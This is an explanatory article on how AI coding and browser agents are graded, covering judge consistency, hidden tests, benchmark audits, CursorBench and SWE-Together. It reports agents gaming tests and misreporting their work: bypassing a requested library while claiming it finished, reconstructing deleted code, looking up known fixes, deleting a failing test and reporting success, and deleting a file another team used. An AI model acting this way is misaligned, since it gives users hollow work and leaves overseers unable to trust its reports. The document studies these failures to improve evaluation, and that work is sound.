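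Some methods gain stability by discarding correct judgements. Zunic recommends running a judge three times and taking the median score. If two runs miss a hidden error and give 96, while the third finds it and gives 10, the median is 96. The company tried asking a fourth model to settle such disagreements, but the fourth model's decisions varied so much that the results became less stable. Zunic calls the resulting judge "consistent, not correct", and the company now accepts that it will miss a few real faults.

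Scripted graders are a clearer example because a script normally gives the same verdict every time it checks the same result. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) describes such scripts as still common in tests of agents that use browsers and desktop software. Qian audited 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the attempts, the grader had rejected a valid result, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken. The audit didn't cover attempts marked as successes, so it couldn't detect false passes.

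To measure validity, Browser Use would need to compare its scores with something outside the grading process. It did this for the January benchmark, where the judge agreed with human labels on 87% of 200 traces, but Yue reports no similar figure for the new rubrics. The live checks are a good reason to expect fewer factual errors than in the rubrics written from one trace at a time, though the flip rate of less than 1% doesn't measure those errors.

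### Does the grader need to be smarter than the agent?

According to Yue, today's leading models complete fewer than 10% of these tasks perfectly, yet models of the same kind write and apply the rubrics. He argues that this can work because a grader only needs to see more than the agent, not to be smarter. He compares the grader to an examiner who learns the correct solution and the usual mistakes by reading every student's answer to the same question.

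If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of finding the right answer, there would be an 85% chance that at least one of eighteen attempts would find it. The grader would then only have to recognise the answer, which is easy if it appears on a page the grader can open.

Real attempts aren't independent, though. If every model overlooks the same collapsed menu, all eighteen traces may contain the same wrong answer. The rubric-writing agent may or may not notice the menu when it visits the site. In the worst case, the attempts always succeed or fail together, and eighteen are no more informative than one.

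Browser Use already relies on a weaker model to grade stronger ones. The October version of its *Best model for browser agents* (2026) ranks models on 180 tasks with weighted rubrics. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, scores 69.6 out of 100 on the tasks itself, while the leading model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scores 81.3. These averages include partial credit, so a model can score well while completing few tasks perfectly. The ranking doesn't show that the judge is right. The judge and the four highest-ranked models all come from OpenAI, so it would be useful to know whether a judge from another company produces the same order.

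The claim is much less convincing when no website or test can settle a disagreement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers in the field scored 135 model-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals in which, after the discussion, a single researcher confidently rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

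Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal in an estimated 77% of pairs. Claude Fable 5, on which Browser Use built its rubric-writing agent, was the best model and matched the label in 60%. The other models did no better than chance, which is 50%.

Baig and colleagues also gave the models examples of the researchers' preferences on other proposals, which helped some models but not others. The models often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked, instead of learning to recognise a good proposal. More reasoning helped Fable 5, whose accuracy rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at the highest setting.

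Some failures came from identifiable biases. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on the 18 affected pairs rose by 17 points.

The 60% measures agreement with experts, so it doesn't prove that the models were wrong about which research would succeed. The experts agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that the models used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The researchers and the models might have judged differently with more time and evidence.

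Models do better at research decisions when they can see results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models chose a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent ran them and reported the outcomes. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the score of the best human expert attempt on each task using less than half as much computing. *TasteVal* tests solving problems rather than grading solutions, but it suggests that the lack of feedback contributes to the poor results on TASTE.

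A Carnegie Mellon experiment shows a similar contrast within one grader's work. According to Inc. Russia, GPT-6 Astra graded 135 papers that AI agents had written about open scientific problems. About 114 failed its check for scientific integrity, mostly because they described work the agents hadn't done, which a grader can detect by comparing the paper with the agent's log. Scientists who reviewed its grading agreed with its conclusions about the direction of the research in every case, but with its assessments of scientific quality in only about two-thirds of cases.

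More material therefore helps when the grader can use it to tell which answer is right. Browser Use's method suits a request for the price of a laptop, because the grader can open the shop's page. If the user asks which of three laptops would be best for a student, the grader can check the prices and specifications, but it can't learn from eighteen recommendations how to weigh battery life against screen size.

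### No reported training on these tasks

Browser Use presents the tasks as environments for reinforcement learning, but Yue doesn't report training a model on them. The regrading test used attempts by models that had never trained against these rubrics. A model that did train against them could learn to exploit the grader's consistent mistakes, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, without raising the flip rate.

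In *WebGym*, Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) built a collection of nearly 300,000 tasks with rubrics and trained agents on the agents' own attempts on live websites, using rubric-based rewards. *WebGym*'s supplement reports that the agents did well on websites they hadn't seen in training and outperformed proprietary models. This makes training on Browser Use's tasks look feasible, but *WebGym* used different tasks and rubrics, so its results aren't evidence of how well Browser Use's safeguards would work.

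No outside group appears to have published results on the 200 released tasks. Browser Use's leaderboard has a similar format, and its code is in the same public repository, but the company doesn't say whether the leaderboard's 180 tasks come from the 200. An outside team could start with a small audit by opening the websites, checking the dated facts and grading a sample of attempts by hand. It could then train a model on the tasks and repeat the audit on the model's latest attempts to see whether the rubrics remain accurate as the model learns to satisfy them.

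## Hidden tests for coding tasks and the case of SWE-bench Verified

Browser Use's graders check an agent's claims against a website. A grader of code can run the code instead of relying on a model's opinion. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models review 2,180 implementations of coding requests, half of which were wrong according to hidden tests. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong ones, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Hidden tests also mislabel some implementations, though.

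### Turning a real change into a test

Suppose a user writes "Server crashes on empty input, fix it". A programmer's accepted fix makes the server return an error message instead, and the programmer adds a few tests for it. A task builder can turn this into a graded task in five steps:

1. Restore the project's code to its state just before the fix.
2. Run the programmer's new tests on the old code and on the fixed code, and keep those that fail before the fix and pass after it.
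3. Add older tests that pass both before and after the fix. These *regression tests* check that the agent doesn't break anything else.
4. Give the agent the old code and the request, but not the selected tests.
5. When the agent finishes, apply its changes to a fresh copy of the old code, add the tests and run them.

Step 2 removes tests that can't measure the fix. If a test already passes on the old code, an agent could pass it by doing nothing, and if it fails on the fixed code, even the programmer's own solution would fail.

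SWE-bench, released in 2023, applies this method to problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. An attempt passes only if every test passes. The problems come from public bug reports rather than private requests to a deployed agent, but a company could apply the same steps to a recorded session that ended in an accepted change.

The fresh copy in step 5 stops an agent from passing by editing the tests. *InfraDev* (Deng, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) applies each agent's changes in a separate container (an isolated computing environment) and replaces the whole test folder with the official one. A missing or unusable change scores zero, but faults in the testing system don't count against the agent. Cursor learned the need for the first of these scoring rules when it discarded attempts with broken tool calls.

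*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) adds the tests to the agent's workspace only after the agent has stopped working. It admits a task only if the untouched project scores at most 0.3 out of 1 and a reference solution earns the full score.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts and 60 of them are correct. The tests reject 10 of the correct attempts and pass 8 of the 40 wrong ones:

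| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Wrong | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| **Total** | **58** | **42** | **100** |

Of the 58 attempts that pass, 50 (about 86%) are correct. The measured success rate of 58% is close to the true 60% because the two kinds of error almost cancel out. Training on these results would still reward eight wrong attempts and discourage ten correct ones.

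A pass is weaker evidence that a solution is correct when the task is harder. If only 10 of the 100 attempts were correct and the tests had the same error rates, about 8 correct attempts and 18 wrong ones would pass. Only about 32% of the passing attempts would be correct.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to correct known faults in SWE-bench. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. The benchmark became a standard way to report a new model's coding ability. The best score then rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks.

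OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and a second team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
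|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which demand a particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Wide tests, which demand behaviour the request doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem with narrow tests, the request is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The programmer who made the real change happened to write a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. A solution that reads type hints correctly but has no function with that name fails with an import error.

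One problem from SymPy, a mathematics library, has wide tests. The real change fixed three separate faults in one function, but the description given to the model covers only one of them. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If no model could pass those fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, roughly three points above the 80.9% that models had already reached. Because OpenAI selected problems that o3 often failed, the audit also provides little evidence about tests that accept wrong code.

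### Memorised patches

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the request doesn't clearly specify. The model's reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of Django, a web framework, introduced it. The model had evidently learned this from public material about the change.

OpenAI then looked for memorised answers more systematically. GPT-5 questioned three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. Since GPT-5 could see the reference patch, another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. For one task, Gemini did this when given only the identification number. OpenAI published examples but no overall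 rate, so it isn't clear how many points memorisation added to each model's score.

Faulty tests make memorisation more valuable. A model that remembers the real change will use the name `get_annotation`, which a model working out its own solution is unlikely to choose. On such problems, the score measures how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks.

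OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. The pass rate of leading models on the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of these tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as possibly faulty. Of those, agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 to be broken, and experienced engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

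This second audit did check for tests that accept incomplete fixes. Engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in 4.1%. The agents may therefore be weakest at finding the fault that does the most harm in training, where a policy can learn to produce the incomplete fixes that such tests reward.

OpenAI traces many of the faults to the original tests, which programmers write to check the change they have just made, not to judge every possible solution. The problem description also often leaves out details that the people involved settled in a long discussion. In the second audit, OpenAI replaced the term "wide tests" with "underspecified prompts". Both terms describe the same mismatch between test and prompt, which a task builder can repair by dropping the test or adding the missing requirement to the prompt.

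### Tests that have to catch wrong patches

InfraDev repairs tests and prompts together. It contains 36 tasks based on real changes to Megatron-LM, vLLM and verl, which are programs for training and running large AI models. The average change affects 17 files and about 1,800 lines. In 24 of the tasks, none of the programmers' own tests checks whether a numerical result is right. Fifteen of the changes were meant to save time, memory or network traffic, and for 13 of those, none of the programmers' tests checks for the saving.

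For each task, an agent writes additional hidden tests, called *probes*:

1. It lists what the real change promises to do.
2. It writes *adversarial patches*, which are deliberately wrong solutions that pass all the official tests but break one of the promises.
3. It writes probes to detect the broken promises.
4. It runs the probes on several versions of the code. They have to pass the reference patch every time, and fail the original code, every adversarial patch and a hollow patch that defines the new functions without making them do anything.
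5. It revises the probes and the adversarial patches until they meet these conditions.

One of the changes makes verl send only the model weights that differ from the last update. An adversarial patch sends all 65,536 values when only 655 have changed. The receiving program still ends up with the right weights, so the official tests pass. The probe counts the values sent, so it rejects the patch.

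A second agent then writes the prompt. The prompt has to state every behaviour the tests check and every function name they use, without explaining how to write the solution. A program rejects the prompt if it omits a required name, and another model rejects it if it gives away part of the answer.

Deng and colleagues gave six models one attempt at each task. Of the 216 attempts, 102 passed the official tests, and 69 of those passed the probes too. If the probes are right, 68% of the official passes were correct, well below the 86% in the example above. The best model, GPT-6 Sol, completed 38.9% of the tasks.

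The prompts mattered just as much. On the 19 Megatron-LM tasks, Deng and colleagues gave two of the models the programmers' original descriptions instead of the fuller prompts, and neither model completed any task with the probes included. Stricter tests without fuller prompts would have forced the models to guess what was required.

Some of the 33 rejected attempts may still have been correct. The probes were checked against only one correct solution, the reference patch, so a probe could require something specific to that patch and still meet all the conditions. Running the probes on a second, independently written solution would test for this. The evidence that the probes reject wrong solutions is stronger, because each adversarial patch is an actual wrong program that they are known to catch.

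The method also takes a lot of computing and expert time. Each attempt can occupy eight GPUs for two and a half hours, and experts chose the tasks by hand from a much larger pool. This is practical for a benchmark of 36 tasks but not for a training set of thousands, at least for software of this kind.

Another drawback of completing the prompt is that real users rarely write such prompts. Tencent WorkBuddy Bench instead uses short, deliberately vague requests in the voice of a product manager or another colleague. They routinely leave out file names, interfaces and edge cases, which the agent is supposed to recover from the project. These requests are closer to production traffic, but they risk the fault that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Checking that a reference solution earns full marks can't rule this out, because a reasonable colleague might also accept other solutions.

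### What test feedback gives away

Agents that can't see the hidden tests write their own. Cuadron and Gupta studied how well this works using 280 chains of 20 requests, built from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request starts from whatever code the agent left after the previous one. Agents submitted their work once their own tests passed, but passing those tests barely reduced the chance of failing the hidden ones. On average, the ten agents completed 51% of the chains.

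The researchers then gave agents limited feedback after a failure. Agents told only that verification had failed repaired between a tenth and a third of their failures in one attempt. When the message also named the failing test, they repaired between a quarter and a half. For two of the models, repeating the bare message for eight rounds raised the share repaired from 30% to between 54% and 59%, and naming the tests once helped about as much as three of those rounds.

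A test's name can therefore reveal much of the expected answer. In the example of the crashing server, an agent that saw the name `empty_input_returns_400` would learn to return error code 400, which the user never mentioned. This helps an agent that has misunderstood the request, but it also lets an agent handle only the named case, which makes the test a weaker check on the rest of the work. In repair attempts, the agent also sometimes broke something that had worked. Even the bare message increased the share of chains where this happened by 3 to 9 percentage points.

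### Building to the test

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) examined what agents do when they can run the tests as often as they like. The agents had to rebuild an existing web page component, a table that lets people sort, select and resize columns, in a different programming framework. They had to deliver it as a reusable library that other programmers could add to their own applications. The 222 tests operated the table in a browser and checked its behaviour against the original.

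A library does nothing visible until an application uses it, so the tests ran on a small demo application that the agent wrote. The researchers gave two versions of GitHub's Copilot agent, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, three attempts under each of three conditions:

- **No access.** The agent never saw the tests, and the researchers ran them afterwards.
- **Access with a caution.** The agent could run the tests and see which ones passed, by name, but not their code. Its instructions described the tests as a development aid and not the goal.
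- **Access without the caution.** The agent had the same access, under looser instructions.

The researchers then inspected four functions of the table (selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation) to see whether the demo used the library's version or had its own copy. They confirmed the result by disabling the library's code and rerunning the tests. In one GPT-5.5 attempt, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled, so the demo evidently wasn't using it. The same change to a Claude attempt caused 12 of the 29 tests to fail.

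| Condition | Tests passed, Claude | Tests passed, GPT-5.5 | Functions bypassing the library, Claude | Functions bypassing the library, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access | 165–189 | 148–173 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Access with a caution | 222 | 161–222 | 0 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Access without the caution | 222 | 221–222 | 4 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

Without access, the agents built real libraries with many gaps. With access, they got nearly perfect scores but often put much of the working code in the demo, where other programmers couldn't reuse it. One GPT-5.5 attempt passed 221 tests with a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, yet its final message listed the library's components as finished.

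The lowest score among the attempts with access to the tests was 161. It came from a GPT-5.5 agent that opened the test program's help page but never ran the tests, and that built a genuine library. Ma and colleagues conclude that using the tests, rather than having them available, led agents away from the request. A single attempt is weak evidence for this, though the pattern in the other attempts is consistent with it.

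Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because the tests were fair. A correct library would have passed all 222, and the agents neither saw the tests' code nor tampered with them. The result still fits the usual definition of reward hacking, at least for reusability. The table itself did improve, though, so someone who only wanted a working table on one page would have been better off with the attempts that had access.

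The experiment covers one task and 18 attempts, and the looser instructions differed from the cautious ones in several ways, so the effect of the caution alone is uncertain. The clearer practical lesson is that the tests ran on something the agent controlled instead of on what the user had asked for. A grader could supply its own demo application and connect the agent's library to it, which the researchers did by hand for the attempts without access. Automating this would require the prompt to specify how an application calls the library, as InfraDev's prompts do.

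### Recovering the answer from leftover files

Well-designed tests can also fail to measure what the developer intended if the agent finds the answer somewhere. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how this happened in training. For some training tasks, an agent deleted a feature from a working project with many tests, leaving the rest working. Composer then had to write the feature again, with the feature's tests as the reward.

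This is an efficient way to make tasks, because the project supplies both the tests and proof that a solution exists. But the deletion was sometimes incomplete. As Composer improved, it found files that programming tools had left behind and used them to work out what the missing code had looked like. It recovered the form of a deleted function in one case and reconstructed the interface of an outside library from compiled code in another. Cursor found these cases with agents that monitor training, but it doesn't say how common they were or how it prevented them afterwards.

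Better tests would not have caught this, because the recovered code may be entirely correct. Cursor wanted Composer to get better at writing features, but part of the reward reinforced searching for traces of deleted ones. That doesn't help a user who asks for a new feature, since there is no deleted copy to find. Composer's exploits in live use, the broken tool calls and needless questions, avoided a penalty, whereas recovering deleted code earned a full reward.

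Benchmarks built from past changes have the same weakness, because the real fix is usually public. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term *solution contamination* for cases where an agent solves a task with information that was not meant to be available and would not be in the realistic setting. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the known fix in 63% of its successful attempts at SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor removed the project's history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Composer 2.5's score fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

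Opus 4.8's score fell by only 14 points, much less than one might expect from the 63%. Looked-up fixes accounted for about 55% of all its attempts, so it could apparently solve most of those problems without looking up the fixes. Part of the drop may come from losing legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that nearly every model tested tried to recover the answer even in a sealed environment where it wasn't available, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that models learned to do this in training environments that leaked answers. Cursor's experience makes that plausible, but testing finished models can't establish where the behavior came from.

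### How often current agents cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of reward hacking. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times. Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it shouldn't.

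| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but small differences mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Some scenarios are also unrelated to hidden tests. In one, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was still using.

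Cheating rates depend heavily on the scenarios tested. CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives much higher rates. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 75% for Gemini and 78% for Grok. The second-best model, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39% of the time, so any OpenAI model in that ranking cheated at least that often. However, TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's models took the first four places in Gray Swan's ranking. Grok and a Gemini model ranked near the bottom in both tests, but neither test's percentages estimate how often a model cheats in ordinary work.

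Even a low rate of cheating can distort training on hard tasks. Suppose a policy cheats in 4% of its attempts at a task and always passes when it does, while its honest attempts succeed 5% of the time. Out of 100 attempts, 4 pass by cheating and about 4.8 pass honestly, so cheating accounts for roughly 45% of the rewards. On an easy task with an honest success rate of 90%, it would account for about 4%. Gui found that models try to recover answers mostly on the hardest problems, which makes the distortion worse.

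Developers therefore need a way to detect cheating that doesn't depend on the tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems where cheating was easy, for example by writing the expected outputs into the code. A model judge detected clear cases very well, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in tasks so that a program can recognise when an agent takes one. This reliably counts uses of the planted shortcuts, but an agent may find others.

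Evidence from real use is scarcer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously overstated their success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent converting a set of tests couldn't get one of them to work, so it deleted that test and reported the conversion as complete.

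## How CursorBench and SWE-Together grade recorded coding sessions

SWE-bench took its tasks from public bug reports. A recorded session with a coding agent is closer to real use, because it contains the request as the user typed it and often the code the user kept. Two benchmarks turn such sessions into graded tasks. CursorBench is Cursor's private test suite, which the company uses to compare models and check new versions of Composer. SWE-Together, which Meta researchers released in June 2026, is public and also imitates the user's later messages. Both rely mainly on *agentic graders*, which are models that can open files, run commands or use other tools before giving a verdict.

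### Tracing committed code back to a request

According to Jain, CursorBench finds tasks using Cursor Blame, a feature of Cursor's editor that links committed code to the agent request that produced it. The developer's request becomes the prompt, and the committed code becomes the reference solution. The sessions come from Cursor's own engineers, and many involve its private code, which is less likely to be in other companies' training data. Cursor refreshes the tasks every few months.

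The *Composer 2 Technical Report* shows that CursorBench prompts leave much of the task unspecified. The median reference solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. Yet the median prompt has only 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks.

In one published task, a developer complains that a job reported failure after three attempts, although the second and third had succeeded. The developer points the agent to the code and the logs, which also contain unrelated warnings. The cause is a bug in esbuild, a tool that translates new JavaScript features into older ones. The translated code never cleared the error from a failed attempt, so the program raised it again after a later attempt succeeded.

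A hidden test for this task could easily be too narrow. One developer might upgrade esbuild, another might change its settings, and a third might rewrite the loop to avoid the affected feature. A test that checked for one of these changes would reject the other two. An agentic grader can read whichever fix the agent chose and judge whether it removes the fault.

It is unclear how well Cursor's graders do this. Jain calls their scoring reliable but gives no error rate. Neither Jain nor the technical report explains whether the grader sees the reference solution, runs the code or gives partial credit. Cursor's leaderboard changelog lists improved grading criteria for some editing tasks in version 3.1, so at least some of the earlier criteria needed work.

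### Is committed code the right answer?

Jain writes that most developer requests allow many valid approaches, which is more accurate than the same post's description of the committed code as the "ground-truth solution". A commit shows only that a developer accepted one solution at one time. Other solutions might also have been right, and the accepted one might have had faults.

The reference is also often a model's work, because Cursor Blame looks for code that an agent produced. The developer's approval is weaker evidence if they didn't read the code carefully, and developers seem to be checking agents' changes less than they used to.

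A second published task shows how a reference solution can settle something the user left open. A developer noticed that some chat responses repeated growing fragments of the same sentence, thought this happened "mostly" in the model's reasoning, and asked how common it was in 954 saved responses. The task requires an exact count. The published core of the reference solution searches only the reasoning, so an agent that also searched the visible answers could follow the request more faithfully but report a different number if the fault also appeared there.

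Choosing tasks by their commits probably also leaves out some of the hardest requests. If no agent did what a developer asked and the developer gave up, there is no commit to trace.

The committed code still proves that the task can be done, and it can show a grader details that the short prompt doesn't mention. It is much less useful as a pattern that every correct answer has to match.

### Comparing CursorBench with live metrics

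Jain reports that CursorBench's ranking of models matches Cursor's live metrics more closely than public benchmarks' rankings do. Those metrics include the Keep Rate and a model's reading of users' replies. CursorBench also separates models better. On the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3%, close to GPT-5's 74.9%, although developers have very different experiences working with models of such different sizes.

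The comparison with live metrics is a useful check because the live data comes from Cursor's customers, not the engineers who supply the tasks. But customers may give their hardest work to the models they trust most, which would make those models look worse. An A/B test would prevent this. Jain describes an A/B test of Cursor's search tool but doesn't say whether the ranking of models came from one. Heule and Katz warn that even the best benchmarks only approximate real use.

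Version 4.0, the current one, adds longer tasks, including investigations and managing jobs. Scores fell sharply from Cursor's version 3.2:

| Model, at its highest listed setting | Version 3.2 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not listed | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.2% | 41.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.5% | 34.1% |
| Composer 2.5 | 56.1% | 27.7% |

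The new tasks provide a rough check on whether Cursor had tuned its own model to the old ones. The company tracked CursorBench scores while training Composer 2, so its researchers could have favoured changes that happened to suit those tasks. Composer 2.5 scored 28.4 points lower on the new version than on the old one. Five other models, each tested at five levels of reasoning effort, dropped by between 21.0 and 28.9 points. Composer's drop is near the top of that range, which is consistent with a small advantage from tuning but not a large one.

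Nobody outside the company can easily repeat these measurements. Epoch AI publishes CursorBench results too, but it takes them from Cursor's leaderboard.

### From 11,260 sessions to 109 tasks

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, started from four public collections of coding sessions. The largest, SWE-chat, supplied 5,851 sessions and 48 of the final tasks. The researchers selected the tasks in three stages:

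1. **Fixed rules.** A program keeps sessions with several real user messages, actual code changes and an identifiable project. It favours public, mature projects and removes sessions where the user wrote most of the final change.
2. **Viability.** A model reads a summary of each session and rejects those whose main result depends on something outside the project, such as a live service, a deployment or private credentials. It doesn't judge whether the original agent's work was correct.
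3. **Construction.** An agent in an isolated environment restores the project to its earlier state and checks again that the task is feasible. It then writes tests and the instructions for a simulated user.

Only 109 sessions, or 0.97%, became tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that in most SWE-chat sessions the agent wrote either all of the code or none of it, so the rule against user-written changes excludes a whole style of working, in which users write the code themselves. The other filters favour requests with clear goals and measurable results. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves little coverage of ambiguous, open-ended requests, which CursorBench deliberately keeps.

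### Replaying the user's intentions

A benchmark can't simply resend the recorded messages to a new agent. If the original user wrote "you forgot to update the tests", the message makes no sense to an agent that has already updated them.

SWE-Together therefore uses a language model to play the user. Before any agent attempts the task, another model analyses the recording and lists the user's goals, their constraints and the circumstances that led to each follow-up message. Each time the agent finishes a turn, the simulated user reads this analysis, a summary of what the agent just did, and a record of its own earlier decisions. It then does one of five things:

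- stays silent, which is the default
- asks a question
- redirects the agent
- adds a requirement
- asks the agent to check something outside the conversation

The recording determines what the simulated user wants and in what order it raises each point, while the new agent's behaviour determines the timing.

Wu and colleagues measured how faithfully the simulated user conveyed the original requests:

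Intent Coverage = 0.70 × recall + 0.30 × precision

Recall is the weighted share of the original requests that the simulated user expressed, and precision measures how well its messages stayed within the original user's aims. The simulated user scored between 0.70 and 0.72 with six of the seven models tested, and 0.68 with GPT-5.5. It therefore treated the models similarly, which matters for a fair comparison.

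Recall was only 0.71 to 0.74, though, so more than a quarter of the original requests were missing or incomplete. These omissions don't matter if the agent had already done what the user would have asked for. Otherwise, the agent could lose points for a requirement it was never given, because the scoring criteria don't change with the conversation. Wu and colleagues don't report how often agents lost points this way.

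### The frozen rubric

The agent that builds each task also writes executable tests, but Wu and colleagues don't use the test results as the main score. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that fixed tests can be too narrow or too wide. Fixed tests can also miss requirements that the user introduces later in the session.

The main score comes from a rubric instead. A model writes one rubric for each task before any agent's attempt is graded, and it may look at the reference patch to see what the recorded solution did. The rubric is then frozen so that a grader can't adjust the criteria to suit a particular solution. For each attempt, an agentic grader inspects the finished project and decides whether each goal is met, citing evidence. A program then adds up the weights of the met goals, as in Browser Use's rubrics, except that the weights total 1 instead of 100. An attempt passes if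 it scores at least 0.85.

Suppose the user reported that a server crashes on empty input, and the original agent investigated before changing anything. An invented rubric might grade the accepted patch like this:

| Goal | Weight | Met by the patch? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty input produces an error message, not a crash | 0.40 | yes | 0.40 |
| Uploaded files get the same protection | 0.25 | yes | 0.25 |
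| Valid input still works | 0.15 | yes | 0.15 |
| The agent finds the cause before editing | 0.20 | no | 0 |
| **Score** | **1.00** | | **0.80** |

The code does everything the user needed, but the patch fails because a patch can't show what the agent did before changing the code.

### Why accepted patches often failed

Wu and colleagues graded the real reference patches with the same rubrics. They could extract a patch for 93 of the 109 tasks. Of these patches, 73 (about 78%) passed, including 57 with a perfect score. The average score was 0.90.

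They give three reasons for the failures. About 35% of the unmet goals concerned process, such as finding the cause first, answering a follow-up question or explaining the change. No patch can meet such goals. Some reference patches were incomplete because the original work was spread over several commits or sessions. Others were imperfect. In one session, the accepted code fixed several related faults but not the main bug.

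A fifth of the accepted patches failed the rubric, even though the rubric writer was allowed to consult them. This is direct evidence against treating accepted code as ground truth. Some failures came from flaws in the rubric and others from flaws in the patch, and only a closer reading of each case can show which.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 63% of the time. Wu and colleagues interpret the 15-point difference from the reference patches as room for improvement. The comparison is approximate because the agents attempted all 109 tasks, while the reference figure covers 93.

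Wu and colleagues also argue that unmeetable goals hurt every submission equally. This largely preserves the models' ranking, but the pass threshold makes the effect uneven across tasks. If such goals carry 0.20 of the weight, no agent can pass, so the task can't separate better agents from worse ones. If they carry 0.10, an agent can still pass but can lose only another 0.05 to real mistakes. The average score, which they also report, has no such cutoff.

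### Counting corrections

Two agents can finish with equally good code after very different amounts of help. To measure the help, a model labels each message from the simulated user. A *correction* states that the work is wrong, incomplete or off track. A *nudge* only hints at a problem, for example by asking whether the agent is sure. New requirements, neutral questions and approval don't count. The total for a session is

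User Correction = corrections + 0.2 × nudges

Two corrections and three nudges therefore count as 2.6. Wu and colleagues report this number separately from the rubric score. Each of the seven models attempted every task twice:

| Model | Average pass rate | Tasks passed both times | User Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 52% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 48% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 46% | 1.59 |
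| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 42% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 35% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 29% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 26% | 2.17 |

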